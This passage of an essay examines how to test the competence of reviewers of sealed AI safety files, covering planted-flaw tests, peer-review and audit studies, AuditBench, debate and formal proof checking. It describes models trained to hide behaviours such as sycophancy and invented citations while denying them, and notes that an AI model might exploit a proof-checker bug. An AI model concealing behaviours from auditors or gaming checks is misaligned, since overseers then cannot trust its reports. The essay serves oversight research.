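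*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how voting can waste knowledge. On 98.4 percent of legal questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, and the best single model on 90.5 percent. The votes didn't show which model to believe. A human panel can do better because a member who reports a flaw can show the others where it is.

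Following up every concern takes time. If five reviewers each wrongly object to 10 percent of the sound parts of a file, and their errors are independent, about 41 percent of those parts will draw at least one objection. The panel therefore has to check each objection, with a new test where possible, and should vote only on objections it cannot settle by checking.

Consensus can work better than a silent vote, since one member may persuade the rest. But members may also defer to the most senior person or settle on vague wording. If five people sign a confidential report, outsiders cannot tell how many were convinced and how many deferred.

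Publishing the disagreement is safer. The FDA publishes its advisers' votes, and METR said that some of its team disagreed with the majority about Anthropic. In the invented review, a dissenting member could write that the troubleshooting questions omit some steps where amateurs fail, without naming those steps. Outside biologists could not check this, but an official who had planned to rely on the majority's verdict would know to ask for a better test. The developer and the majority should be able to remove dangerous details from a dissent but not suppress it.

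## Testing whether a reviewer is competent

Panels and specialists help only if they can find flaws, and the official who appoints them often cannot judge whether they have that ability. Most officials would look at degrees, past posts and publications. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared such credentials with editors' ratings of 2,856 reviews by 306 reviewers for a medical journal. Academic rank, formal training in statistics and experience of leading funded research did not predict better reviews. Reviewers who had finished their training less than ten years earlier did slightly better, but nothing the researchers measured was a strong predictor.

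Credentials in testing AI also go out of date. In January 2026 METR expanded the set of tasks it uses to measure how much work AI agents can do on their own. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the three months to February, describes the new set as already nearly saturated, meaning that its tasks were becoming too easy for the best models. METR had also been running randomised trials of how much AI speeds up programmers. These became unreliable, partly because some programmers withheld the tasks they expected AI to speed up most. Someone who had mastered both methods in 2025 would have needed to learn new ones within a year.

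Biology and statistics change more slowly than methods for testing AI agents, so a biologist's doctorate is worth more than a year-old certificate in agent testing. But a doctorate only shows that someone knows the subject, and they can still fail to notice that a result is missing from a 400-page file.

### Planting flaws and counting the misses

A tester can measure a reviewer's ability to find flaws by inserting known flaws into the material and counting how many the reviewer finds. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this method for computer programs in the early 1970s, and software engineers call it error seeding. It suits confidential review because the tester knows the right answers in advance and doesn't have to wait for a disaster to learn whether the reviewer was right.

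Suppose a tester plants 20 flaws in a copy of the 400 pages. The reviewer finds eight of them, along with six others that specialists confirm are real. The reviewer's detection rate for planted flaws is 8 ÷ 20, or 40 percent. If the reviewer also found 40 percent of the real flaws, the file contains 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15 real flaws, and the reviewer missed nine.

With only 20 planted flaws, luck has a large effect on the result. The 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 19 to 64 percent, so the file might contain from 9 to 31 real flaws. The range should be even wider, because the reviewer could by chance have found four or eight real flaws instead of six. With 100 planted flaws and the same detection rate, the range would narrow to about 12 to 20, but a file with a planted flaw on every fourth page would no longer resemble a real one.

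The calculation assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. If the reviewer is half as likely to notice a real flaw as a planted one, the file contains 30 real flaws and the reviewer missed 24. If the tester plants arithmetic errors but the real flaws are badly designed experiments, a weak reviewer will look good.

Planted flaws can expose a blind spot that two reviewers share. If neither understands refusal training, comparing their lists of flaws won't reveal that, but a planted flaw about refusal training will. The tester has to understand the subject well enough to plant one.

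The tester also needs to count false alarms. A reviewer who objects to every paragraph will catch all 20 planted flaws and be useless.

### Medical papers with errors put in

Medical journals have tested their own reviewers. In a study published in 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues inserted eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor making reviewers sign their reports made a significant difference. Reviewers who did not know they were in a study performed about as well as those who did.

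*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 BMJ reviewers. Each reviewer received three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often noticed biased randomisation, a fault in how patients are assigned to treatments, which can make a trial's result meaningless. More than 60 percent of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper spotted it, but fewer than 40 percent of the others did.

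Even in their own profession, these reviewers missed about seven in ten major errors. The figures probably understate what they could do with more effort. Journal reviewers are usually unpaid and spend a few hours on a paper, and one who finds a fatal error has little reason to list the other eight. A confidential reviewer with several weeks and a salary should do better. But an official who appoints a qualified expert should not assume the expert will find most of the flaws.

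Training did not help much. Schroter and colleagues gave some reviewers a face-to-face course, others a package to study alone, and a control group neither. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten trials, found only one that measured the effect on detecting errors. Trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors, and untrained reviewers found 2.7. In a BMJ trial of such training, summarised by ASAPbio, which promotes more open peer review, the benefit had disappeared six months later. Cochrane has little confidence in most of this evidence, and the courses were short. A month of working beside a good evaluator might achieve more, but finding out would require testing the trainee afterwards.

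### Laboratories that recognise the test

American medical laboratories routinely take tests of this kind. For many common analyses, an outside organisation sends the laboratory samples whose contents the organisation already knows, usually five at a time and three times a year. The laboratory generally has to get at least 80 percent right, or 100 percent for blood groups. A laboratory that repeatedly fails the test for an analysis may have to stop offering it.

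The law tries to prevent two ways of cheating. A laboratory has to test the samples the same way it tests patients' samples, so it may not run them five times and report the average unless it does that for every patient. It also may not send them to another laboratory for a second opinion, and a laboratory that does so deliberately can lose its certificate.

Honest staff may still take more care when they recognise a test. In 1985 scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control reported on 13 laboratories that had tested urine samples for drugs without knowing that the samples came from the scientists and not from ordinary patients. The laboratories' error rates ranged from 11 to 94 percent on samples containing barbiturates and from zero to 100 percent on samples containing cocaine. The scientists concluded that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew to be tests. Godlee's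 reviewers showed no such difference, but they knew at most that they were in a study, and their licence to work did not depend on the result.

Airports test screeners during their normal work by using software to add the image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener learns that the image was fake only after responding. This produces a continuous record of each screener's performance, but only on the threats in the image library. In 2015, undercover investigators reportedly got mock weapons and explosives past screeners at American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts.

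The number of planted flaws also affects how well people search. In a laboratory experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer may therefore do much better on a test with a planted flaw every few pages than on a real file with three serious flaws in 400 pages.

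### Inspecting audits after the fact

Financial regulators check finished work instead of planting errors in it. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and decide whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. In 2023 they found too little evidence in about 46 percent of the audits they examined, and in 2024 in about 39 percent.

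The inspectors look mainly at the difficult parts of risky audits, and a company's figures can be right even if its auditor checked them badly. These rates therefore do not mean that nearly half of American companies publish false accounts. No one knows how many faults the inspectors missed. Audit oversight still has a great advantage over AI safety, because the board has tried to find out how often qualified professionals do inadequate work.

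Auditors have cheated on both kinds of check. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four largest firms, paid $50 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges. Some of its staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, and improved the working papers before the inspectors arrived. Others had shared answers to internal training exams, or changed a computer setting so that they could pass with less than a quarter of the answers right. In 2022 Ernst & Young paid $100 million because some of its accountants had cheated on exams, including the ethics exam for their licence.

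Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Its inspectors would need to see the sealed evidence, because a published summary would not show them whether a reviewer had missed something. They would also have to understand the evidence better than the reviewer did, which makes inspection a poor remedy when experts are scarce. Testing reviewers on evidence with planted flaws requires expertise only to prepare the list of flaws, and a clerk can then check the reviewers' answers against it.

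### AI models with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to AI models, as Marks and colleagues had done with a single model and four human teams. They trained versions of Llama 3.3, a model that anyone can download, to each show one of 14 unwanted behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four versions for each behaviour, combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to admit to it, which gave 56 models.

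The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model at length and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another AI model decided whether any of the guesses was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0 percent with its best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Tools that inspect a model's internal workings improved the results for some models and worsened them for others.

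The same 14 behaviours were far easier to find in some versions than in others. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest group and 22.2 percent on the hardest, although the groups differed only in how the researchers had trained them. The planted-flaw estimate can therefore be badly wrong. An auditor who finds six real problems would estimate a total of 12 using the easiest group's rate and 27 using the hardest group's. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which group real frontier models resemble most, and they warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may leave clearer traces than ones that arise naturally.

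Access to a tool did not ensure that the agent could use it. In two thirds of the runs that offered a simpler version of the text tool, the agent never tried it. In another case, the agent had summaries that plainly described a model growing increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but it misread this as sycophancy and so failed to identify the behaviour. This is a small-scale example of an expertise gap, in a setting where the researchers could prove that the evidence was sufficient.

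The scoring was generous because nine wrong guesses carried no penalty. A developer would not invite back a human evaluator who made ten accusations, nine of them false. The scores are for one AI agent and its tools, so they do not measure how well any human evaluator would do. Sheshadri and colleagues used an agent partly because people cannot repeat a test once they have learned the answer. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety tests, credits AuditBench with measuring the quality of auditing, which the field often takes for granted.

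### What assessors have to prove

People who write standards for AI assessors agree that competence matters. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, argues that the experts who check AI systems must be trusted. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) calls current efforts fragmented and largely ad hoc. But the main schemes mostly record an assessor's qualifications or set the conditions for their work.

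ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) is an international standard for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems. It has clauses on technical competence, on demonstrating knowledge and experience, and on personnel records. It also covers independence. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which an Indian accreditation body uses, reproduces a rule that certifiers may not sell their clients consulting on AI or risk management. None of the headings in ISO/IEC 42006 mentions testing auditors on a case with known faults. According to ISO, it supplements an older standard for certifiers. That older standard lists exams and observation among the possible ways to evaluate auditors but requires neither.

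A requirement for experience can mean little. An earlier version of a related standard for information security required four years of work in the field, while the current version requires "sufficient" experience. Someone asked European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, whether six months was enough.

ISO/IEC 42006 would not cover the 400 pages in any case. *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025), from ICAEW, the English and Welsh accountants' institute, stresses that the standard applies only to audits of a company's policies and processes for AI. A company with a dangerous model could therefore pass such an audit.

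METR helped launch the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators. The forum's first standard, AEF-1, covers the conditions of an evaluation, such as independence and access. These conditions protect evaluators from interference, but an incompetent evaluator could also meet them.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) acknowledges that the quality of existing certificates is hard to establish, and that none come from a body accredited by the national accreditation service. The government decided to begin with a code of ethics and a list of skills, and to consider certifying individuals later. It thought the market too immature to certify methods or accredit firms, partly because a certificate might imply a consensus on best practice that does not exist. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* announced the group that began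 this work in June 2026 and has an initial term of one year. Its members include the National Physical Laboratory, which specialises in measurement and would be a natural choice to design a practical test.

That caution is reasonable for a certificate meant to last for years. A planted-flaw test requires less agreement, because experts who disagree about the best way to measure a model's abilities can still agree that a file is incomplete if it has no results from tests in which the model didn't refuse.

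The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), written for an association of AI developers, says assessors should demonstrate that they can protect secrets before they get privileged access. It also lists the scientific and technical expertise they should have, but doesn't propose that they demonstrate it. It says that qualification standards are at an early stage and that few people combine skill in testing models with deep knowledge of a field. If such people are scarce, a practical test would be especially useful because it could find competent people who lack the usual credentials.

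### A test for the reviewer of the 400 pages

The reviewer could sit a test before the review begins, using a file on a model that the developer has withdrawn:

1. The test's authors leave in the real flaws that earlier reviewers found and add others, for a total of 20. Half concern biology, and half concern test design and statistics.
2. Some of the flaws are omissions. The authors might remove the results for the version without refusal training and see whether the reviewer asks for them.
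3. They mark 20 sound passages that look odd, to measure false alarms.
4. The reviewer gets the same time per page, tools and access to staff as in the real review, and must explain why each flaw matters.

Suppose the reviewer finds seven of the ten flaws in test design and statistics but only one of the ten in biology. If the reviewer were equally good at both, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time. The overall score of 40 percent does not show this difference, so the authors should report each field separately. Given this result, the reviewer should appoint a biologist, who should then take the biology half of the test.

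A test of this length can exclude very poor reviewers but cannot rank good ones. If the pass mark is 10 out of 20, a reviewer who finds 20 percent of all flaws will almost never pass, one who finds 40 percent will pass about a quarter of the time, and one who finds 60 percent will fail about one time in eight.

During the real review, the tester could plant about five more flaws in the reviewer's copy of the file. Five are too few to score one review, but after a dozen reviews a reviewer will have faced 60 planted flaws, which provides the track record that secrecy normally prevents. The tester must reveal the planted flaws after the reviewer submits a list of findings and before anyone writes the final report, so that no false evidence influences a safety decision. For the same reason, planted flaws should never go into a filing that the law requires to be true.

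A public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute should write the test, with help from specialists who work for neither the developer nor the reviewer. The developer would have to supply old files and check that the planted flaws look realistic, but it should not choose the flaws, because it could pick easy ones to make a friendly reviewer look good or impossible ones to discredit a strict reviewer. Flaws from real reviews are the best material. METR's discovery that Anthropic had misjudged the training pressure on its models' reasoning would make a good question once few candidates remember it. Even flaws from real reviews tend to be easier to find than most, since somebody found them.

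Reviewers could cheat on the test, as accountants have on theirs. A firm might send its best people to the test and its junior staff to the review, so the result should apply only to the named individuals who took it. Candidates may pass questions on to friends, so each test needs new questions, which the pace of change in the field would require anyway. A candidate might also recognise planted passages by their style, particularly if an AI model wrote them all. The test writers can check for this by asking someone with no relevant expertise to pick out the planted passages.

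If the reviewer finds something embarrassing during the live review, the developer could falsely claim that it was one of the planted flaws. To prevent this, the tester should give the reviewer a cryptographic fingerprint of the list of planted flaws before the review starts. When the tester later reveals the list, the reviewer can use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has added to it.

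## Can a weaker reviewer judge stronger experts with help?

A reviewer who finds only one of ten planted biology flaws might find more with help from a person or AI model that is better at biology. Researchers test such help with a design called sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021. Non-experts answer hard questions with help from an AI model that is better at the subject than they are but makes mistakes. Experts who are better than the model then grade the answers. If the assisted non-experts do as well as the experts, the same kind of help might also work on questions that no available expert can grade.

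Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested a simplified version of this question in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using an answer key in place of the experts. People who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than they did alone. They also did better than the assistant did alone, so they were not just copying it.

The planted-flaw test can also measure how much an assistant helps the reviewer. The reviewer would repeat the biology half with an assistant, using a new file, and a biologist and the assistant would each examine the same file on their own. If the reviewer and assistant together find six of ten flaws and the biologist finds seven, the assisted reviewer is doing nearly as well as an expert. If the assistant finds eight on its own, the reviewer is making the result worse.

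### One adviser or two

An adviser who is wrong can easily mislead a non-expert. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues therefore proposed debate in 2018, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a less capable judge. They hoped lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, where a single adviser defends one answer and the judge asks questions.

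Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence about human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each pair for three rounds. Each judge picked a statement before and after reading a debate. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

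After a debate, the judges' accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent, a statistically significant gain. With a single adviser, it fell from 51 to 49 percent. Debate therefore corrected more mistakes than it caused, but the judges' accuracy was still low. After the debate, 53 of 92 judges answered correctly, and guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about one time in eleven. That is too unreliable to justify releasing a dangerous model on a reviewer's judgment.

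Combining several judges' votes and giving more weight to confident votes raised accuracy from 46 to 65 percent. Discussion after the debate added nothing. Judges who were at least 85 percent confident were right 75 percent of the time, but only 28 percent of judges were that confident. A reviewer could therefore report a confidence level with each finding, so officials can treat the doubtful ones as undecided.

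Weaker AI judges benefited less reliably. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. An agency that saves money by using a cheap model as the judge cannot assume that debate will make up for the model's weakness.

### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a possible explanation for such mixed results. In the experiment, a strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Neither the solver nor the critic had to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

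The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models. Judges in those pairs approved wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, because the critic gave them something specific to check, such as an input that made a program fail. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The judges also tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it.

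Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and a program is easier to check than a claim about biology. But their two conditions make sense for any critic the reviewer of the 400 pages appoints. The critic should first show, on a file with planted flaws, that they can find more of them than the reviewer can. Each objection should come with a check the reviewer can carry out, such as rerunning the troubleshooting test with ten attempts per question.

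A single written critique may be enough. In the experiment, one critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

### A story that the judge could not read

An older experiment is more encouraging, and its design closely resembles a sealed review. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. Two AI debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. The debaters could quote from it, and software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The judge read three rounds of argument, at most 900 words in total, and chose an answer.

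| Help for the judge | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

In earlier research, people who could read the stories answered such questions correctly 89 percent of the time. Debate brought human judges close to that accuracy. Khan and colleagues found that making the debaters more persuasive made the AI judges more accurate, whereas making a single adviser more persuasive made them less accurate.

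The hidden story is like a sealed file. A developer and a critic could both read the 400 pages and argue before an official who sees only short excerpts. A clerk could certify that each excerpt matches the file, except that letters replace the laboratory steps. The British parliamentary committee could hear the dispute over METR's redacted evidence this way, without receiving the whole report.

However, the judges in this experiment lacked access to the story, not the expertise to understand it. Anyone who reads English can understand a sentence from a story, but a quotation from a laboratory report may mean nothing to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that future models may differ from their judges in reasoning ability as well as information. They also note that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story. Quotations are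 less useful for exposing an omission, because a critic cannot quote results that the developer left out. The clerk would instead have to certify that the file never mentions them.

### When the judge can see everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing an expertise gap. The study used AI judges on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, debate usually helped, but every judge did best when it could read the article itself. When nothing was hidden, debate gave the weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

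Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but consultancy was easy to beat because the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. On questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, the adviser chose correctly 84 percent of the time, and judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. A reviewer who learns biology only from the developer's biologists is in much the same position as those judges.

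When an opponent answered the adviser, judges became much better at rejecting the adviser's wrong choices and somewhat worse at accepting its right ones. This tradeoff is good for a safety review because rejecting a sound claim causes a delay, while accepting a false one could kill people.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate can fail if the honest side knows that an argument is wrong but cannot find the mistake. The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. It arose in experiments that were not designed to produce it.

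*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates obfuscation with an example from arithmetic. A quick test can show that a huge number is not prime without revealing what divides it. Suppose a dishonest debater, Alice, claims that such a number is prime. She splits the possible divisors into ten ranges and says that none contains an actual divisor. Her opponent, Bob, knows from the test that she is wrong, but he doesn't know which range to attack. She splits whichever range he picks into ten smaller ones. A judge who sees Bob fail to find the error may side with Alice.

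A long safety argument could have the same problem even if everyone involved is honest. A critic might see the model give dangerous advice and still be unable to say which of 300 reassuring tests was badly designed.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob doesn't have to find the mistake:

1. Alice splits her claim into parts.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each part is true.
3. Alice picks one part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.
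4. They repeat this with the chosen part until they reach a question that a person can judge directly.

Alice earns more the further Bob's estimate is from the truth, but only if she correctly says whether it is too high or too low. Suppose one in ten parts of an argument is false and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each part a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point, so she gains almost nothing from an argument that neither of them understands.

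Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can on average defeat a false argument with computing effort comparable to Alice's. An honest Alice can also win if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. If the probability that each part is wrong is at most *ε*, the probability that the conclusion of a *ρ*-stable argument is wrong is at most *ρ* × *ε*.

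A reviewer can use this idea without running a debate. Suppose a developer claims that its model helps with none of ten laboratory steps, and the claim about each step has a 2 percent chance of being wrong. A single error would make the conclusion false, so the conclusion could have a 20 percent chance of being wrong (*ρ* = 10). Suppose the developer instead names five steps, any one of which would stop an amateur even with the model's help, and each of these claims also has a 2 percent chance of being wrong. The amateur would succeed only if the developer were wrong about all five, which has at most a 2 percent chance (*ρ* = 1). The reviewer can see without knowing biology that the second argument is less vulnerable to errors, but a biologist would have to estimate the 2 percent.

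The method requires Bob to reject some true arguments because they are unstable. The bound on his work also grows by a factor of more than 80 million when the number of parts rises from two to ten. The proof concerns AI models trained to play this game, so it is not evidence about how human experts behave. An earlier version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem, even though its authors specialize in catching flawed arguments. The mistake came from the definition of stability, and three of the authors found and corrected it.

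In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the advisers instead work together to reduce their dispute to simpler points that a weak judge can check. In the invented review, the developer's biologist and the neutral one could jointly write down the fact they disagree about and a test that would settle it. This would save the reviewer a lot of work if both want the answer, but a developer in a hurry to release its model may not want it.

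### Proofs that a computer can check

Reviewers need the least expertise when software can check every step of an argument. Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results, so a reviewer does not have to understand the proof or trust whoever wrote it.

OpenAI's release of mathematics papers in October 2026 shows how much automated proof checking can do. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the papers, written by an internal AI model, covered 372 problems. The company withdrew three because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45 percent of the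 papers came with code for the proof checker Lean, but these three did not. Lean would have rejected the faulty step.

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the one the paper claims to prove. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quotes Xena's finding that the code for around 38 of 290 results does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only an intermediate result, Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the paper, not that it proved the conjecture. A reader who knew only that the paper had Lean code could easily have thought it did.

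A reader's comment under the blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) explains that formal checking shows whether people built what they specified, but not whether the specification was right. Comparing a formal statement with the intended one takes some knowledge of the field, but far less work than checking the proof.

The checker can also have faults. Lean had a bug of the kind that can let a false proof through, and an AI model under pressure to succeed might exploit one. Xena therefore recommends several tests before anyone relies on AI-written code, and notes that nobody has yet run them systematically on OpenAI's papers.

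Some claims about the invented model could take a form that software can check:

| Claim | What software could check | What a person would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored 41 percent | The score follows from the logged answers and the answer key | Whether the answer key is right |
| The developer tested the model that it sells | The fingerprints of the weights match | Whether the filters around the model are the same |
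| The filter blocks every request that names a listed organism | A proof about the filter's code, if it works by simple matching | Whether dangerous requests name an organism |
| The model gives amateurs no substantial help | Nothing | The whole claim |

The last claim matters most, and nobody knows how to write it in a formal language, because it depends on what amateurs find difficult. A developer could prove the first three and still have a model over the danger threshold. The proofs would still help, because they would leave the reviewer's few experts more time for the last claim.

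### An AI assistant for the reviewer

Most reviewers who get help from AI will ask one model questions and decide whether to believe its answers, rather than stage a debate or commission a formal proof. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares this with consultancy, and bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If a check passes 30 percent of false claims and the reviewer makes a mistake in one check in ten, up to 40 percent of false claims could pass. Three independent checks would reduce that maximum to about 6 percent. Asking the same model three times would not, since it may repeat its mistake.

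A reviewer who knows little about the subject is unlikely to notice that an assistant is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models tried to persuade people of true and false claims. Both kinds of claim persuaded unsure people equally well, but false claims were relatively less successful with people who were already confident of the truth. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, because 45 percent of the initial answers people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

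The assistant may also share errors with the model under review, as AI models on a panel do with one another. If the developer used its own model to grade the troubleshooting test, an assistant from the same company may miss that model's grading errors. An assistant from another company would be better, but the biologist should still check a random sample of the grades.

An assistant supplied by the developer adds another risk, because the developer controls how it is trained and can change it during the review. The developer also has an interest in the result, and Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. Using an offline model with downloadable weights avoids this problem, but sometimes only the developer's own tool can search the developer's logs. The reviewer should then ask someone independent to test the tool on logs with planted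 examples of bad behaviour.

A reviewer can use even an unreliable assistant to suggest questions. If the reviewer asks why a score of 41 percent might be misleading, the answer might include refusal training, the number of attempts or the choice of questions, and the reviewer can raise each with the developer or the biologist. A bad suggestion wastes only an hour, but the reviewer should give almost no weight to an answer that nothing is missing from the file, because acting on it would mean ending the search.
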